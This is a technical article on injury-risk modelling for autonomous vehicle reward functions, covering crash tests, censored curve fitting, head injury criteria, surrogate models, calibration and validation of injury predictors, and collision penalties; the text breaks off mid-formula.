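Some crashes that matter to the designer of an autonomous vehicle rarely appear in crash records. For example, robotaxi passengers may want to recline, and in a frontal crash the lap belt then carries much of the load and can break the wing of the hip bone. *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis* (Hanggi, Kong and colleagues, 2025) cites a search of a US crash database covering 2004 to 2020 that found 14 people with such belt fractures. That is too few for a risk curve, and crash records don't give the force on the bone.

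Where crash records are thin, laboratory tests can provide estimates of injury risk. Researchers apply a load to a body, or part of one, and fit a curve relating injury risk to force, bending or stretching. A simulation can then calculate the load in a crash that nobody has recorded, and the curve converts that load into a risk.

### Donor bodies, dummies and computer models

Only tests on donated bodies show human bones breaking under crash loads. Researchers strap a whole body to a sled that stops like a crashing car, or mount a single bone in a testing machine, and afterwards look for fractures. A donated body has no muscle tension, so it can't brace. It also can't show concussion, and donors are scarce and mostly old.

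A crash dummy can be reused in many tests, and it records accelerations, forces and deflections. Those readings mean little until researchers put a dummy and a donor body through the same test and match the dummy's reading to the body's injury. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) describes many such paired tests for THOR-05F, a new dummy that represents a small woman in frontal crashes. Making a dummy more humanlike can also make it more fragile. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that rear-seat tests permanently bent the ribs of the 2018 version. In the redesigned version, the standard deviation of each reading stayed below 10% of its average across three dummies and four laboratories.

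A finite element human body model divides a virtual body into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. It can estimate how much brain tissue stretches, which a dummy can't measure, and researchers can change its posture and shape. They still need data from donor bodies or real crashes to determine how much stretching causes an injury. Many pedestrian studies use a model of rigid segments linked by joints, which takes less computation and predicts how the head moves but not what happens inside it.

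### Fitting a curve when the breaking force is unknown

Hanggi and colleagues removed the soft tissue from the pelvises of ten women aged 23 to 84 and separated the left and right wings. A machine then pressed seat-belt webbing against each of the 20 wings at about 1 m/s. Fourteen wings broke at known forces between 1,135 and 8,759 N. The other six results are right-censored, meaning that the recorded force is only a lower limit on the breaking force. The webbing tore first in four of these tests, and the bone did not break in the other two. One unbroken wing reached 9,096 N.

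If a specimen breaks in a single impact and researchers have no record of when it broke, the result is left-censored, meaning that its breaking force is at or below the peak force. If a specimen survives one load and breaks under a heavier one, the result is interval-censored.

Hanggi and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve, which is common in this field:

P(F) = 1 − exp(−(F/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the strength of the bone and k sets how steeply risk rises with force F. Software picks the values that make the whole set of results most likely, by multiplying together one term for each test:

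| Test result | Term |
|---|---|
| Broke at exactly F | Slope of the curve at F |
| Still unbroken at F | 1 − P(F) |
| Broke at some force up to F | P(F) |
| Unbroken at A, broken by B | P(B) − P(A) |

For the women's data the fitted k was 1.754. With k held at that value, and only exact and right-censored results, the best λ has a simple formula:

λ^k = (sum of F^k over all 20 tests) / (number of fractures at a known force)

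The six censored tests add to the sum but not to the count of 14, so they raise λ to about 6,390 N. This puts the 50% risk of fracture at about 5,200 N. An analyst would underestimate the pelvis's strength by discarding the six tests, which would lower the 50% point to about 3,800 N, or by counting them as fractures, which would lower it to about 4,200 N.

Treating left-censored injuries as exact has the opposite effect. According to *Uncertainty Evaluations for Risk Assessment in Impact Injuries*, it tends to shift the curve towards higher forces, so a given force looks safer. The paper analysed 37 experiments, which it calls a relatively large number for injury biomechanics. Hanggi and colleagues put their own effective sample at between 10 and 20, because the two sides of one pelvis tend to have similar strength.

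### Differences between people

Age had the clearest effect on the pelvis. After adding 22 tests on men's bones from an earlier study, Hanggi and colleagues obtained this curve, with F in newtons:

P = 1 − exp(−(F / exp(9.810 − 0.020 × age))^1.877)

The curve can be applied to reclined seating. In sled tests with reclined donor bodies and no padding in front of the knees, the fracture occurred in two of five men and two of three women, at peak belt forces between 5.8 and 7.8 kN. About 90% of the belt force reaches the relevant part of the bone, so at a belt force of 6.6 kN the formula gives a risk of about 31% for a 30-year-old and 91% for an 80-year-old. The size of the age effect is uncertain. In the formula, the bone loses 63% of its strength over those 50 years, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 80%.

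Sex had no significant effect in these tests, but the interval includes differences of a quarter or more in either direction. From crash records, NHTSA estimates that a woman's risk of death in similar crashes was 18.3% higher than a man's in vehicles from model years 1960–2009, and 6.3% higher in those from 2010–2020. In frontal crashes, women also had higher odds of most injuries graded AIS 2 or above, notably leg injuries. For most injuries graded AIS 3 or above, the difference was not statistically significant. A reward that counts only MAIS3+ injuries would therefore omit most of the difference that NHTSA could detect.

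Predicted injury also depends on body build. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions* (Lindgren, Kleiven and Li, 2025) describes a comparison of two virtual men, one of average American or European build and one of average Chinese build, who differed by 9.6 cm in height and 10 kg in weight. In the same 40 km/h sedan impact, the predicted peak brain strain was 23% higher in the Chinese model, but the comparison could not show whether height, weight or shape was responsible.

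The evidence is weakest for children. Very few donor bodies are children's, so engineers mostly scale down adult results. Pedestrian tests represent a child with little more than a smaller head-shaped impactor aimed at the bonnet.

US rules still use an older female dummy, the Hybrid III 5th percentile female, in frontal compliance tests and airbag tests (Federal Register, 2025). It represents a woman smaller than about 95% of others. THOR-05F represents the same size of woman more faithfully. On NHTSA's scale of likeness to donor bodies, where lower is better, it averages 1.21 against 2.66 for the Hybrid III, and the gap is widest at the chest. NHTSA released THOR-05F's design documents in November 2025, but in January 2026 Hutter and colleagues listed its injury criteria as unfinished, so its readings could not yet be converted into injury risks with any confidence. The U.S. Department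 of Transportation will consider it for compliance tests only once a final rule is published, and NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that new-car tests were not expected to use it until 2027 or 2028.

Better injury-risk curves for women and older people would improve population-average risk estimates even if the reward ignored each person's age and sex. Whether the reward should ignore them is a separate ethical decision.

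### One impact, from bumper to brain

Lindgren and colleagues reviewed research on cars hitting adult pedestrians from the side at 40 km/h, the speed that the standard European tests represent. They found more than 40 factors that may affect the injury to the head.

The bumper strikes the leg, and then the leading edge of the bonnet strikes the thigh or hip. The height of that edge largely determines where the head lands, and it was the strongest influence in 252 simulations. On a low sedan the body rotates over the bonnet and the head tends to hit the windscreen, while on an SUV the head tends to hit the bonnet. A high edge also increases the load on the neck. The designer knows the vehicle's shape, so most of the uncertainty arises later in the impact sequence.

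The body's motion is much harder to predict. The head's speed and landing point depend on the pedestrian's height, which way they are facing, and where they are in their stride. In tests on four donor bodies, the two tall ones had more severe head impacts than the two short ones. Living pedestrians also react. When 40 volunteers faced a simulated accident at a street crossing, their responses included running, stopping and stepping back.

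Then the head strikes the car. The most widely used measure of that impact is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [average of a between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Here a is the head's deceleration in multiples of gravity, the times are in seconds, and the window is usually 15 milliseconds. A steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives 1,000, and researchers commonly regard higher values as life-threatening.

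A rough calculation shows how errors grow at this step. If a head arriving at speed v stops steadily over a distance d, its deceleration is proportional to v²/d and its stopping time to d/v. HIC is then proportional to v⁴/d^1.5. Overestimating the head's speed by 10% raises HIC by 46%, and making the stopping distance five times longer divides HIC by 11. In a physical experiment, increasing the gap beneath a bonnet from 20 to 100 mm reduced HIC from 5,000 to 500, a factor of 10, which is close to the calculated ratio.

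Where the head lands matters because some parts of the car are much stiffer than others. In tests representing a 40 km/h collision, HIC exceeded 5,000 at the bonnet hinges, while the centre of the windscreen is one of the softer places. In simulations at 45 km/h, HIC ranged from 360 to 1,200 depending on the angle of the windscreen. Carmakers can measure the stiffness of their own vehicles, and the United States has begun to publish test results. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met its new criteria. But a vehicle about to hit someone can't predict to within a few centimetres where the head will land.

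The last conversion, from the blow to the injury, depends on which injury measure is used. HIC does not account for rotation, which the brain is sensitive to, so researchers have proposed alternatives such as the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC). The two can give different results. In one set of whole-body simulations, making the bonnet panels about 1 mm thicker more than doubled HIC on average, but most changes in bonnet stiffness had no significant effect on BrIC. Brain strain from a finite element model is closer to the injury itself, but it depends considerably on how the modeller represents the windscreen glass.

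Lindgren and colleagues leave out the pedestrian's fall to the ground, partly because it is unpredictable and partly because several studies attribute only a small share of head injuries to it. This omission is harder to defend for tall vehicles because they may run the person over.

### Checking laboratory results against real crashes

A long-standing objection to all this evidence is that living people in traffic, unlike laboratory specimens, tense their muscles and dodge, and their bones have flesh around them. Hanggi and colleagues concede that the bare bone may have helped tear the webbing, since soft tissue would have spread the load. They reply that the fractures looked like those in whole-body sled tests, and that the forces in the two kinds of test overlapped. That answers the objection about isolated bones, but not the objection that dead bodies don't tense their muscles or dodge.

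Researchers reconstruct real crashes that have documented injuries. They estimate the speed and posture, simulate the collision with a human body model, and check whether the calculated load is high where the person was hurt. With enough reconstructions, they can also build a risk curve. *Development of a repetitive traumatic brain injury risk function* builds one from real pedestrian collisions, using measures of head rotation and brain strain. It treats every value as an exact injury threshold, although an injured person's threshold may be anywhere below the strain they experienced. This probably makes a given strain look somewhat safer than it is.

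Reconstructions also depend on facts nobody recorded. If investigators don't know the pedestrian's stride or orientation, several combinations of assumptions may reproduce the same injury. A fair test includes the plausible combinations and reports the spread of results.

Researchers can also start with injury statistics and see whether laboratory tests reproduce them. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) chose two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, that had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. Dummies of an average woman and an average man went through rear impacts at 16 km/h in both seats. The dummies moved noticeably differently, so the male dummy's results could not substitute for the female dummy's. Two seats are a small sample, but the test concerns whiplash, which a driving reward can easily miss because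 it is usually graded AIS 1, well below the MAIS3+ threshold.

### Replacing slow simulations

A detailed crash simulation is far too slow to run in the last second before a collision, or in a training run with millions of crashes. Engineers therefore run a set of detailed simulations in advance and fit a fast approximation to the results. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) calls this approximation a surrogate model, which learns the relation between inputs and outputs instead of solving the physics each time.

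In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026), a neural network takes 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor to predict how a vehicle structure deforms in a crash. The equivalent simulation takes about 15 minutes for the simplified vehicle in the study and 10 to 15 hours for a full one. Predicting a million crashes with the network would still occupy one processor for 30 days, and the network is too slow to use in an emergency.

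A much simpler model can run on board. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, replaced a detailed model of a 2010 Toyota Yaris with a single mass on a spring, and chose the spring's stiffness to match the detailed model's force and deformation. When the car hits a rigid barrier, its kinetic energy compresses the spring, so

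½mv² = ½kx², which gives x = v√(m/k)

Here x is the peak crush of the car's front and k is the stiffness. Two 80 kg passengers raise the car's mass from 1,247 to 1,407 kg and the crush by about 6%. Pickering and Burnham treat a crush of less than 0.59 m as low risk because the passenger compartment stays intact. This method takes almost no computing time, but it ignores the occupants' age and seat belts, and people can be seriously injured in a compartment that keeps its shape.

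A surrogate can predict the effects only of variables included in its inputs. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) predicts 13 measures of leg injury from ten numbers, seven for the shape of the car's front and three for the forces with which it pushes back. These inputs suit a stylist comparing bumpers, but they don't include impact speed, so the model couldn't be used to compare braking with swerving. A surrogate for driving would need many simulations that vary speed, angle and the person struck, and any errors in those simulations would carry over into its predictions.

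### An injury predictor that runs in milliseconds

Surrogates can also learn directly from crash records. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 5,942 US crashes between two sedans and used it to choose emergency manoeuvres. Its nine inputs are delta-v, the collision angle, the point of impact on each car, the ratio of the cars' masses, seat belt and airbag use, and the driver's age and sex.

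The output is a probability for each of four bands of the Injury Severity Score, which is the sum of the squares of the worst AIS grades in the three most injured body regions. The bands are coarse enough that a single AIS 2 injury, which scores 4, falls in the same band (4 to 14) as a single AIS 3 injury, which scores 9.

The network put 81.9% of cases in the right band and took about 3 milliseconds per prediction. Wang and colleagues compare that accuracy with 52.3–62.5% for earlier regression models, but they say that models tested on different datasets are not directly comparable. Since most people in the records had slight injuries or none, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the network predicts severe cases. The team added artificial examples of the rarer bands to help the network learn from them. Oversampling severe crashes in this way can inflate the predicted risks unless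 someone corrects for it.

In an emergency, the program evaluates 25 options, each pairing one of five levels of braking or acceleration with one of five steering angles. For each option, a simple collision model based on conservation of momentum estimates the delta-v, angle and points of impact. The network converts these estimates into injury probabilities, the program uses a set of weights to combine them into one score, and the car takes the option with the lowest score. Running the 25 predictions one after another would take about 75 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

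The team tested the program on 200 reconstructed crashes involving human drivers, letting it take over between 0.1 and 1 second before impact. With half a second left and only one car under its control, it reduced the modelled injury score by a median of 29.4%, and by between 2.1% and 76.0% in individual crashes. When both cars ran the program and communicated, half a second was enough to avoid 55.5% of the crashes, but with 0.2 seconds left the reduction was only 9.1%. Emergency braking alone did worse than any version of the program.

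Much of the gain came from choosing a better kind of crash. In one case the program turned a head-on collision into a side impact and cut delta-v from 4.29 to 1.63 m/s. In another, communicating cars crashed at a slightly higher delta-v than cars without communication (2.93 against 2.76 m/s) to keep the impact away from the driver, and the modelled injuries were lower. If the network's injury estimates are right, a reward based on delta-v alone would have favoured the more harmful of those two crashes. However, Wang and colleagues could not explain all of the network's estimates. It assigned a much higher risk to one collision angle, which might reflect a weak part of the car body or a shortage of data.

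The network predicts injuries only to drivers in sedans, so it can't estimate the risk to the pedestrian in the one-second conflict. The 29.4% is also a prediction, made by the same network that selected each manoeuvre. Any crash whose risk it underestimated was therefore more likely to be selected and to count as a success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit, and they recommend scoring the results with a second, independent model.

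## Testing an injury model before it is used in training

Training can teach a vehicle to favour crashes whose harm the injury model underestimates, so developers should look for the model's errors before training starts. The first tests check whether the model ranks crashes correctly and whether its injury probabilities are accurate. Later tests check whether those probabilities hold for newer cars, other countries and particular groups of people. The last test checks whether using another credible model would lead to different manoeuvres.

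### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to crashes that injure someone than to crashes that don't. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random crash with a serious injury has a higher predicted risk than a random crash without one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed injury frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the crashes it gives a 10% risk cause the injury.

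A model can rank crashes well by injury risk and still give the wrong probabilities. In the invented example below, models A and B have the same AUC because they rank the crashes identically. Model B's odds of serious injury are ten times too high, as they would be if its training data oversampled serious injuries tenfold.

| Crash | Observed serious injuries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
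| Pedestrian, slow impact | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Car occupant, side impact | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Pedestrian, fast impact | 25% | 25% | 77% |

In the earlier example, braking had a 90% chance of the slow impact and swerving had a 20% chance of the fast one. The expected harm to the pedestrian was 0.018 for braking and 0.050 for swerving. With Model B, these figures become 0.153 and 0.154, so the two manoeuvres look almost equally harmful.

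If the model overstated every risk by the same factor, the car would still make the same choice between two crashes, but it would trade off injury against travel differently. Doubling every risk has the same effect as doubling the weight on injury, so the car would drive more slowly than its designers intended.

Errors that differ between people or crash types also distort the choice of crash. Werling and colleagues consider a car that runs into the back of another, and combine a frontal-impact curve for one vehicle with a rear-impact curve for the other. The chance that at least one of them contains an injured person is

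P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With risks of 5% and 1%, P is about 6%. If the second curve is five times too high, it also gives a risk of 5%, so P is nearly 10% and the two vehicles appear to need equal protection.

Two numbers summarise calibration, as van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, explain. The analyst fits two equations to test cases:

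ln(observed odds) = a + ln(predicted odds)

ln(observed odds) = a′ + b × ln(predicted odds)

A negative intercept a means the predictions are too high on average. A slope b below 1 means they are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

Van den Goorbergh's team trained models to recognise malignant ovarian tumours using data from 2,695 women, 19% of whom had one. For some models, the team first balanced the two classes by discarding, duplicating or synthesising records, a common remedy when an outcome is rare. When tested on 674 other women, the models had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The calibration intercept was close to zero without balancing, but between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. At −1.50, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 18%.

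Those models were logistic regressions. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites later work in which balancing raised the apparent AUC of some machine learning methods, but the predicted risks were often still too high. The neural network for emergency manoeuvres may also overestimate risk, because it too was trained on artificial severe cases.

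A model that ranks crashes badly needs better inputs or a different form, because rescaling its output cannot supply missing information. If a model ranks crashes well but has the wrong intercept, the analyst can refit the intercept alone on data with the real proportion of injuries.

### A field test on newer cars

General Motors' OnStar service alerts emergency services after a crash and estimates whether anyone is badly hurt. Its developers fitted the models for this estimate to US crash databases, with inputs such as delta-v, crash direction and seat-belt use, so the models closely resemble the occupant injury curves a reward designer might use.

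Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues, in *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm*, tested one version of the algorithm on 924 people in 836 Michigan crashes. Eleven had a severe injury, meaning an Injury Severity Score of at least 15. The AUC was 0.946, higher than the 0.872 on the database used to build the model. But only 8 of the 69 people with a predicted risk of at least 20% had a severe injury, or 12%. The model predicted the risk that anyone in the vehicle would be severely injured, so the expected share per person is slightly lower. The team also found fewer severe injuries than expected, and suggested that the newer cars in the test protected people better than those in the database.

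Owen, Wang and Zhang, in *Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, tested a later version that predicts risk for each seat, on vehicles from model years 2013 to 2020. Their published counts for front-seat occupants yield a rough calibration table:

| Predicted risk | Occupants | Severely injured | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 114 | 14 | 12% |
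| 5% to 20% | 284 | 5 | 1.8% |
| Under 5% | about 1,360 | 5 | 0.4% |

The model ranks the groups correctly, but its probabilities are too high in the upper two. Most of these cases have only a police injury code, which is a rough measure, but the 543 drivers with hospital records show the same pattern. The model gave 63 of them a risk of at least 20%, and 6 of those 63 had a severe injury. If each had faced a 20% risk, a count of 6 or fewer would occur about 2% of the time.

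Owen and colleagues call the front-seat results strong, which is fair as a verdict on ranking. As a basis for decisions they look worse. A 20% threshold implies that one necessary trip to a trauma centre justifies up to four unnecessary ones, and the model produced about seven. Van den Goorbergh's team recommends a measure called net benefit for this purpose:

Net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

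Here TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false ones, t the threshold and N the number of people. The numerator is 14 − 100 × 0.25 = −11, whereas raising no alarms would score zero. An emergency service could still decide that about seven unnecessary trips for each necessary one are acceptable. Errors in the model matter more in a reward function, because it multiplies the probability itself by the injury weight.

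Some severe injuries have causes that no crash model can predict. Two of the severely injured drivers had predicted risks of 0.5% or less. One had apparently suffered a medical emergency before the crash, and an object had come through the other's windscreen.

### Later years and other countries

Injury models usually still rank cases by injury risk fairly well when tested on later crashes. *Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm Based on Select Vehicle Category* (Ejima, Goto and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.854 in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of its own dataset, and 0.817 on US crashes from 2017–2019.

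An injury model can become less well calibrated even when it is applied in a similar country. Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury*, tested a Swedish model for recognising severe injuries on 29,709 Norwegian trauma patients, not all of whom were injured in road crashes. The AUC was 0.83 and the average error was small, but the calibration slope was 0.79. Taken alone, that slope means that a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 9%, and a predicted 90% to about 85%. The error at low risks would matter more in a driving reward, because most conflicts carry a low risk.

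Local records sometimes lack the data for such a test. Swedish crash records contain no impact speeds, so *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) could not check German curves against Swedish injuries. It instead compared the cars' weights and model years and the occupants' ages and injuries in the two countries, found them similar, and concluded that the curves apply in Sweden. A large difference would have been a good reason to reject the curves, but similarity is weaker evidence for them because it does not establish that the same impact speed carries the same risk in both countries.

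German pedestrian injury curves look less suitable for China. Staack, Labenski and colleagues compared crash records from the two countries and found higher collision speeds and fewer cars with pedestrian protection in the Chinese data. A curve based on impact speed already accounts for the difference in speed but not the difference in pedestrian protection.

When a model fails on new data, the developer should refit it or restrict it to the population it came from.

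### Subgroups and the number of serious injuries

An injury model can be right on average because its errors cancel. Monfort and Mueller found that pickups injure pedestrians more severely than cars do, except in slow impacts. A risk curve that ignored vehicle height could therefore pass a calibration test on all US traffic while underestimating injury severity for pickups and overestimating it for cars.

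An assessor therefore needs results broken down by vehicle type, crash direction, speed, age and sex. If the model fails for one group, the reward will protect people in that group too little or too much relative to everyone else. The usual fix is to add an input to the model or fit a separate curve for that group.

Most validation samples are too small to test an injury model reliably. Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and their co-authors report that their update "significantly improved" sensitivity, the share of severe injuries the model correctly predicts, from 63.4% to 72.7%. Their sample had 11 severe injuries, so the improvement amounts to one more person correctly identified. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 11 runs from 39% to 94%. Owen and colleagues left out rear-seat passengers because fewer than five had severe injuries.

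Lubbe and colleagues began with 2,235 occupants of modern cars in Germany, which sounds ample until the sample is split by crash type:

| Crash type | Occupants | MAIS3+ injuries | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car into object | 600 | 48 | 8.0% (6.0–10.5%) |
| Head-on | 836 | 34 | 4.1% (2.8–5.6%) |
| Side, occupant on the struck side | 441 | 12 | 2.7% (1.4–4.7%) |
| Side, occupant on the far side | 358 | 7 | 2.0% (0.8–4.0%) |

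The relative standard error of a small estimated risk is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of injuries. Seven injuries give a relative standard error of 38%. Estimating the average risk to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100 injuries, and estimating how risk changes with speed takes more.

With so few injuries in the data, assumptions about missing crashes can change a risk curve substantially. For occupants on the struck side, the curve based only on recorded crashes reached a 10% risk of MAIS3+ injury at 140 km/h. After Lubbe and colleagues added an estimate of the injury-free crashes that the German database omits, the curve reached 10% at half that speed.

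Larger tests are possible when the outcome is death, which official records capture well. *Development, and Internal, and External Validation of a Scoring System* describes a Spanish model that predicts death within 30 days of a crash. The validation sample included 80,288 people, about 0.5% of whom (roughly 400) died.

### Adding synthetic crashes

Crashes of automated vehicles would be the most relevant test data, but few have hurt anyone badly. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 1,477 crashes, of which 1,336 caused no injury, 109 a minor injury and 32 a moderate or worse injury.

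The team trained the model on 70% of the crashes, which would include about 22 of the 32 worst. Its balancing formula raises that class to about 143 cases, so about 120 of them would be synthetic. Bad synthetic crashes could distort the model, so the team generated more than it needed and screened them.

Three models of different kinds, trained only on real crashes, judge each candidate. The screening can use up to four scores:

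- the average probability that the three models give to the candidate's injury label
- the lead of that label over the next most likely one
- the share of models that vote for the label
- how close the candidate lies to real crashes

The program ranks candidates within each injury class. A candidate ranks first if no other candidate in its class does at least as well on every score and better on at least one.

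The best version used every score except the vote. It raised balanced accuracy, the share of each class identified correctly averaged across classes, from 0.358 without screening to 0.377. A model that always predicted "no injury" would score 0.333. The share of minor injuries identified rose from 12.1% to 17.6%, or from about four to about six of the 33 in each test set. The model identified no moderate or worse injuries. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because this version was the best of 16 on the test crashes.

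The model's predicted probabilities also have problems. The average predicted chance of a minor injury was 13.5%, but minor injuries made up 7.4% of the sample. For moderate or worse injuries, the prediction was about 1% on roads with limits up to 35 mph, where most of the crashes happened, compared with 2.2% in the whole sample. The inputs include the posted speed limit, the month and the vehicle's mileage, but not impact speed, so a reward based on this model could not distinguish a 14 km/h impact from a 45 km/h one. Li and colleagues intend the model for safety monitoring, where this matters less.

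The screening selected more plausible cases. Among the real crashes nearest to each synthetic minor-injury crash, the share that also caused a minor injury rose from 12% to 17%. But the generator and the three judging models all learned from the same few severe crashes. If those crashes include no child, plausible-looking synthetic cases provide no evidence about children. The injury label also comes from the generator, not a doctor, so a test on synthetic crashes measures agreement with the generator.

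Synthetic cases can contaminate even a test on real ones. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* describes an experiment on random data, where no model should beat an AUC of 0.5. The models scored far higher when the researchers added synthetic cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the data first.

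### Swapping one injury curve for another

These scores don't measure whether an error in the injury model changes what the car does. A more direct test is to find the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm in each of a set of conflicts, substitute another credible injury curve while keeping everything else the same, and count how often the preferred manoeuvre changes. Lubbe and colleagues make a similar comparison for speed limits, using the speeds implied by two versions of an injury curve. The test described here for emergency manoeuvres is a proposal.

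Suppose that braking leaves a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 km/h. Swerving leaves a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of hitting them at 45 km/h. Combining these gives 20 conflicts. The first curve is the German one that Campolettano and colleagues applied to collisions in Los Angeles:

P(AIS3+) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.257 − 0.073v)), with v in km/h

The alternatives come from Monfort and Mueller's US formula, with the pedestrian's age and sex set to the sample average and the vehicle's height set to either the sample average or the median pickup's height. Of the five braking impact speeds, the table gives the highest at which braking still has the lower expected harm.

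| Chance of collision if swerving | German curve | US curve, average vehicle | US curve, pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 km/h | 15 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 20% | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 30% | 25 km/h | 25 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 40% | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |

Replacing the German curve with the average US one changes the choice of manoeuvre in 1 of the 20 conflicts. That change hardly matters, because the expected harms of the two manoeuvres are within 1% of each other under the US curve. Replacing the German curve with the pickup curve changes the choice in 4 conflicts. The most serious change is in the conflict with a 15 km/h impact after braking and a 10% chance of a collision after swerving. Swerving has the lower expected harm under the German curve, but 2.3 times the expected harm of braking under the pickup curve. The analyst should therefore report the extra harm from each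 changed choice as well as the number of changes.

A full test would take conflicts from driving logs, weight them by how often they occur, and include the upper and lower confidence limits of each curve. It would test only the injury model, not the finished driving policy. If changing the curve often changes the choice, and a wrong choice would do much more harm, the injury model is too uncertain to use for those conflicts, however good its AUC. Even if the choice rarely changes, the curves may share an error. The German and US curves both exclude children, so swapping them cannot reveal errors in predicting injuries to children.

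### The minimum record

An assessor should ask for a short record of each injury curve in the reward. The last column gives an example record for Monfort and Mueller's serious-injury curve.

| Item | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The exact injury threshold and the source of the diagnosis | MAIS3+ or death, from medical records |
| Population | Place, years, road users, vehicles, number of crashes and number of injuries | 202 US pedestrians hit by the front of a passenger vehicle, 2015–2022 |
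| Speed range | The speeds at which there are data | 5 km/h and above, with the middle half between 19 and 61 km/h |
| Missing groups | People, vehicles and crash types with few or no cases | Under-16s, side contacts, trucks and buses; only 18 pickups |
| Intervals | Uncertainty in the risk, including at the ends of the speed range | Odds rise by 7–13% per km/h |
| Validation | AUC, calibration intercept and slope on new crashes, overall and by subgroup | Comparison with earlier curves, but no test on separate crashes |

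A developer who wanted to use this curve in a reward would first have to validate it on crashes that were not used to fit it.

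## Turning injury risk into a reward

A designer with a usable injury curve still has to decide how heavily to weigh the probability of injury against completing the trip. Many published reward functions use no injury model and instead penalise the collision itself or the impact speed.

### Penalties for contact, speed and injury

The fixed penalty is the simplest form:

r = −C if there is a collision, and 0 otherwise

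*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets C at 50 and adds 100 points for reaching the destination. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives 3,000 as an example value for a car that has to stop between two others. The effect of either penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards. If a crash loses 50 points, arriving earns 100, and the other terms are ignored, driving scores better on average than staying parked when more than one trip in three succeeds.

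A second form adds the squared speed v at contact:

r = −(ηv² + λ) if there is a collision

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a car to brake for pedestrians. They argue that without the speed term, the car would have no incentive to slow down before an unavoidable crash. But they set η to 0.01 and λ to 100, so the speed term adds less than 3% to the penalty at the speeds they simulated, up to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h).

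The same reward penalizes braking, to discourage the car from stopping too early. In the one-second conflict, braking from 50 to 14 km/h would reduce the collision penalty by about 1.8 points and add about 1.3 points of braking penalty. The gentler crash still scores better, but only by half a point out of 100, a difference that random variation in training could easily obscure.

The review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes a version with a much smaller constant, −x(v² + 0.5), in which speed dominates. A third form replaces speed with the probability of injury, summed over the people involved:

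r = −Σ P(injury to each person)

The table applies these penalties to the earlier choice between braking, which has a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 14 km/h, and swerving, which has a 20% chance of hitting them at 45 km/h. It counts only harm to the pedestrian, and v is in m/s.

| Collision penalty | At 14 km/h | At 45 km/h | Expected penalty, braking | Expected penalty, swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
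| Fixed, 10 points | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.01v² + 100 | 100.2 | 101.6 | 90 | 20 |
| v² + 0.5 | 15.6 | 156.8 | 14 | 31 |
| Probability of death, German curve | 0.0035 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Probability of serious injury, German curve | 0.038 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.055 |

The first two penalties favour swerving and the other three favour braking. In this conflict, squared speed does as well as an injury curve and needs no injury data. Between 14 and 45 km/h, squared speed rises tenfold, while the risk of serious injury rises sevenfold and the risk of death fifteenfold.

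A squared-speed penalty fails when the car has to choose what to hit, because it is the same for hitting a pedestrian or a stationary car at 50 km/h. According to the two fatality-risk curves that Porav and Newman used, the pedestrian's risk of death is 8.3%, while the risk for each person in either car is about 0.2% if the cars have equal mass.

An injury-based reward can also be too narrow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected Collision Avoidance Driving Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised the estimated Injury Severity Score of the car's own driver:

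ISS = exp(2.011 × 10⁻⁷ × ½MΔv² + α)

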